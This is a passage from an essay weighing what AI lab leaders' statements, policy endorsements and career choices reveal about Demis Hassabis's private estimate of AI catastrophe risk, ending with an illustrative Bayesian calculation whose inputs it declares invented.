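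Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier lab would give outside evaluators continuous access, much like that of its own employees, to check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law would otherwise prevent such an agreement. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as it could be verified. Amodei stressed that he was not asking companies to halt training, only to take enough time to make each model safe and have others confirm it.

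Hassabis wrote on X that this proposal's "direction is correct", though he thought the details needed refining (Hindustan Times). It is close to what he had said in January and to his own July plan for a standards body that could coordinate a slowdown. It also answers some of the objections he had raised to the pause letter in 2023. He had asked who would monitor a halt, and Amodei suggested evaluators inside each company. Amodei's own objection to a pause in 2023 was that researchers could not have used the time well. He wrote that the models of that time were too simple, and that studying them would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

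This endorsement does not show that Hassabis's estimate is close to Amodei's 25%, because lab leaders who seem to differ about the danger have supported similar policies. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described Hassabis, Altman and Amodei as converging on "remarkably similar prescriptions", and Altman also backed the September proposal. Someone could support that proposal only because of the damage a rogue swarm might do to the internet, which would be a disaster but would not kill everyone. When asked at Davos about jobs and public anger, Hassabis said that society needs time to adjust. He could want a slower pace for that reason even if he thought the risk of extinction was tiny.

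A wish to slow down does tell us a little more when it comes from someone who expects AI to cure diseases, because he must believe that delay costs lives. About 60 million people die in the world each year. Suppose that AGI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, so that a year's delay costs 6 million lives, and that the delay would remove a share r of the risk of extinction. With 8.2 billion people alive, the delay saves more lives than it costs if the risk is above:

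p* = 6 million / (r × 8.2 billion)

The threshold p* is about 7% if a year's delay removes a hundredth of the risk, 0.7% if it removes a tenth, and 0.15% if it removes half. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could "greatly reduce" the risk, and someone who agreed would need only a small p to want the delay. Any social benefits of going slowly would lower the threshold further. Hassabis's wish for a slower pace therefore makes an estimate of one in a million unlikely, but it is compatible with almost anything from a fraction of 1% upwards.

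Some of his remarks suggest less alarm. In October he told the Wall Street Journal that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation", and warned against making laws before people understand the technology. Kanchwala thinks this is hard to reconcile with Hassabis's warning in Dublin. Someone who put the risk at 30% might well prefer clumsy rules to none, since even those would probably slow the companies down. But if by "wrong regulation" he meant rules that increase the danger, for example by slowing only the most careful companies, his remark is consistent with any estimate of the risk.

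Readers of his July essay have drawn opposite conclusions about how worried he is. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* described his plan as potentially "a mandated pause", which is stronger than anything he wrote. Mowshowitz, in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, thought the essay's statements implied far more danger and urgency than the plan did. He has a point, because testing models for up to 30 days before release is a modest response to a technology that Hassabis compares to fire. But if Hassabis limited the plan to what he thought Washington would accept, its modesty is not evidence of how large he thinks the risk is.

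### Why building AI does not reveal a low estimate

One argument is that Hassabis must think the danger from AGI is small, because he keeps working to build it. Many people find it hard to believe that anyone would spend a career building something they thought might kill everyone.

The argument would be sound if he were the only person who could build AGI. But he thinks others would build it anyway, so he can't reduce the risk to zero by stopping. He has to compare the risks with and without Google DeepMind taking part. Suppose he thinks the chance of extinction is 30% if it takes part and 32% if it doesn't, because a less careful company would take its place. By staying, he would reduce the expected number of deaths by 2% of the world's 8.2 billion people, or 164 million. Someone who put the two risks at 0.30% and 0.32% would make the same choice. The choice depends on which risk is higher,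 so staying could be right whether both are very low or very high.

Amodei gives this reason openly in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He writes that not building AI would either deprive people of its benefits or place it in the hands of authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That he continues shows that he thinks it can be done, but he also thinks there is a 25% chance that things will go very badly. Hassabis could likewise think that AI can be built safely and still see a substantial chance that things will go very badly.

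Hassabis also worries about a world without AI, which gives him a reason to build it that doesn't depend on his competitors. Someone who thinks the world is in serious trouble without AI might accept a considerable risk to get it, just as a very ill patient might agree to an operation that a healthy person would refuse.

None of this shows that staying in the race is the right decision. A laboratory that joins a race may also speed it up, and in the example above Hassabis should leave if his presence raised the risk from 32% to 33%. Amodei admits this tension, since a leading company has more influence over how careful the others are, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". The head of every laboratory can also claim that others would build the technology anyway. They could all be right about each other and still end up in a race that none of them wants. The belief is also very convenient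 for people who enjoy the work and profit from it.

But the argument's convenience is a reason to doubt it, not evidence that Hassabis has a low estimate. His staying in the industry is slight evidence that his estimate is low, because some people with high estimates leave. Turner, who puts the risk at one in three, resigned from Google DeepMind, although his stated reason was the Pentagon contract. Others, such as Hubinger at Anthropic, put the risk above 10% and stay.

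### Combining the clues

Bayes' rule can combine his signature with other clues. In this illustrative example, the inputs are again invented. Suppose we start with three equally likely bands for Hassabis's private probability of an AI catastrophe: below 1%, between 1% and 10%, and above 10%. For each clue, we multiply each band's probability by the chance of seeing that clue if his estimate were in that band, then rescale the results to add up to 100%.

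He would say "non-zero" whichever band his estimate was in. The probabilities are therefore multiplied by the same number, and nothing changes.

Suppose someone in Hassabis's position would have signed the 2023 statement with a probability of 0.4 if he put the risk below 1%, 0.7 if he put it between 1% and 10%, and 0.8 if he put it above 10%. The first number is fairly high because even someone who puts the risk at 0.5% has good reason to call it a priority. Dividing each number by their total, 1.9, gives about 21%, 37% and 42%.

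Hassabis has also said that he expects things to go well. Suppose the probability that he would say this is 0.9 if his estimate is in the lowest band, 0.7 if it is in the middle one and 0.2 if it is in the highest. Multiplying again gives 0.36, 0.49 and 0.16, which rescale to about 36%, 49% and 16%.

| His private estimate | At the start | After "non-zero" | After signing | After expecting things to go well |
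|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 33% | 33% | 21% | 36% |
| 1% to 10% | 33% | 33% | 37% | 49% |
| Above 10% | 33% | 33% | 42% | 16% |

The table seems to support a moderate estimate, with about one chance in six that Hassabis puts the risk above 10%. But that result depends heavily on the 0.2, which is probably too low. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 15% could honestly say that he expects things to go well, since he thinks there is an 85% chance of avoiding one. Amodei, who puts the risk at 25%, told the Davos audience "I'm not a doomer" and called himself an optimistic person. If we raise the 0.2 to 0.6 and change nothing else, the results become about 27%, 37% and 36%. The chance that Hassabis puts the risk above 10% more than doubles, and the results are close to the probabilities we started with.

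The reader's starting estimate matters just as much, and two people who disagreed about Hassabis before seeing this evidence would still disagree afterward. In the original version, the signature and the optimism together multiply the odds of the middle band against the lowest by 0.49/0.36, or about 1.4. A reader who began by thinking the lowest band four times as likely as the middle one would still think it about three times as likely.

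The calculation also assumes that, once we know which band his estimate is in, we can learn nothing more from his signature about whether he would express optimism. That is unlikely, because he explained both the signature and the optimism to Mallaby in the same conversation, and both suit a man who wants people to take the danger seriously without giving up on the technology. Such a person might sign and also say "it's going to go OK" with an estimate in any of the three bands, in which case we learn less from the two clues together than the table shows.

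The error becomes much larger if we count every interview as new evidence. Hassabis has called himself a cautious optimist many times. If we treated five such remarks as independent evidence, each with the original probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the chance that he puts the risk above 10% would fall below one in a thousand. We would seem almost certain about his private estimate only because he had repeated the same answer.
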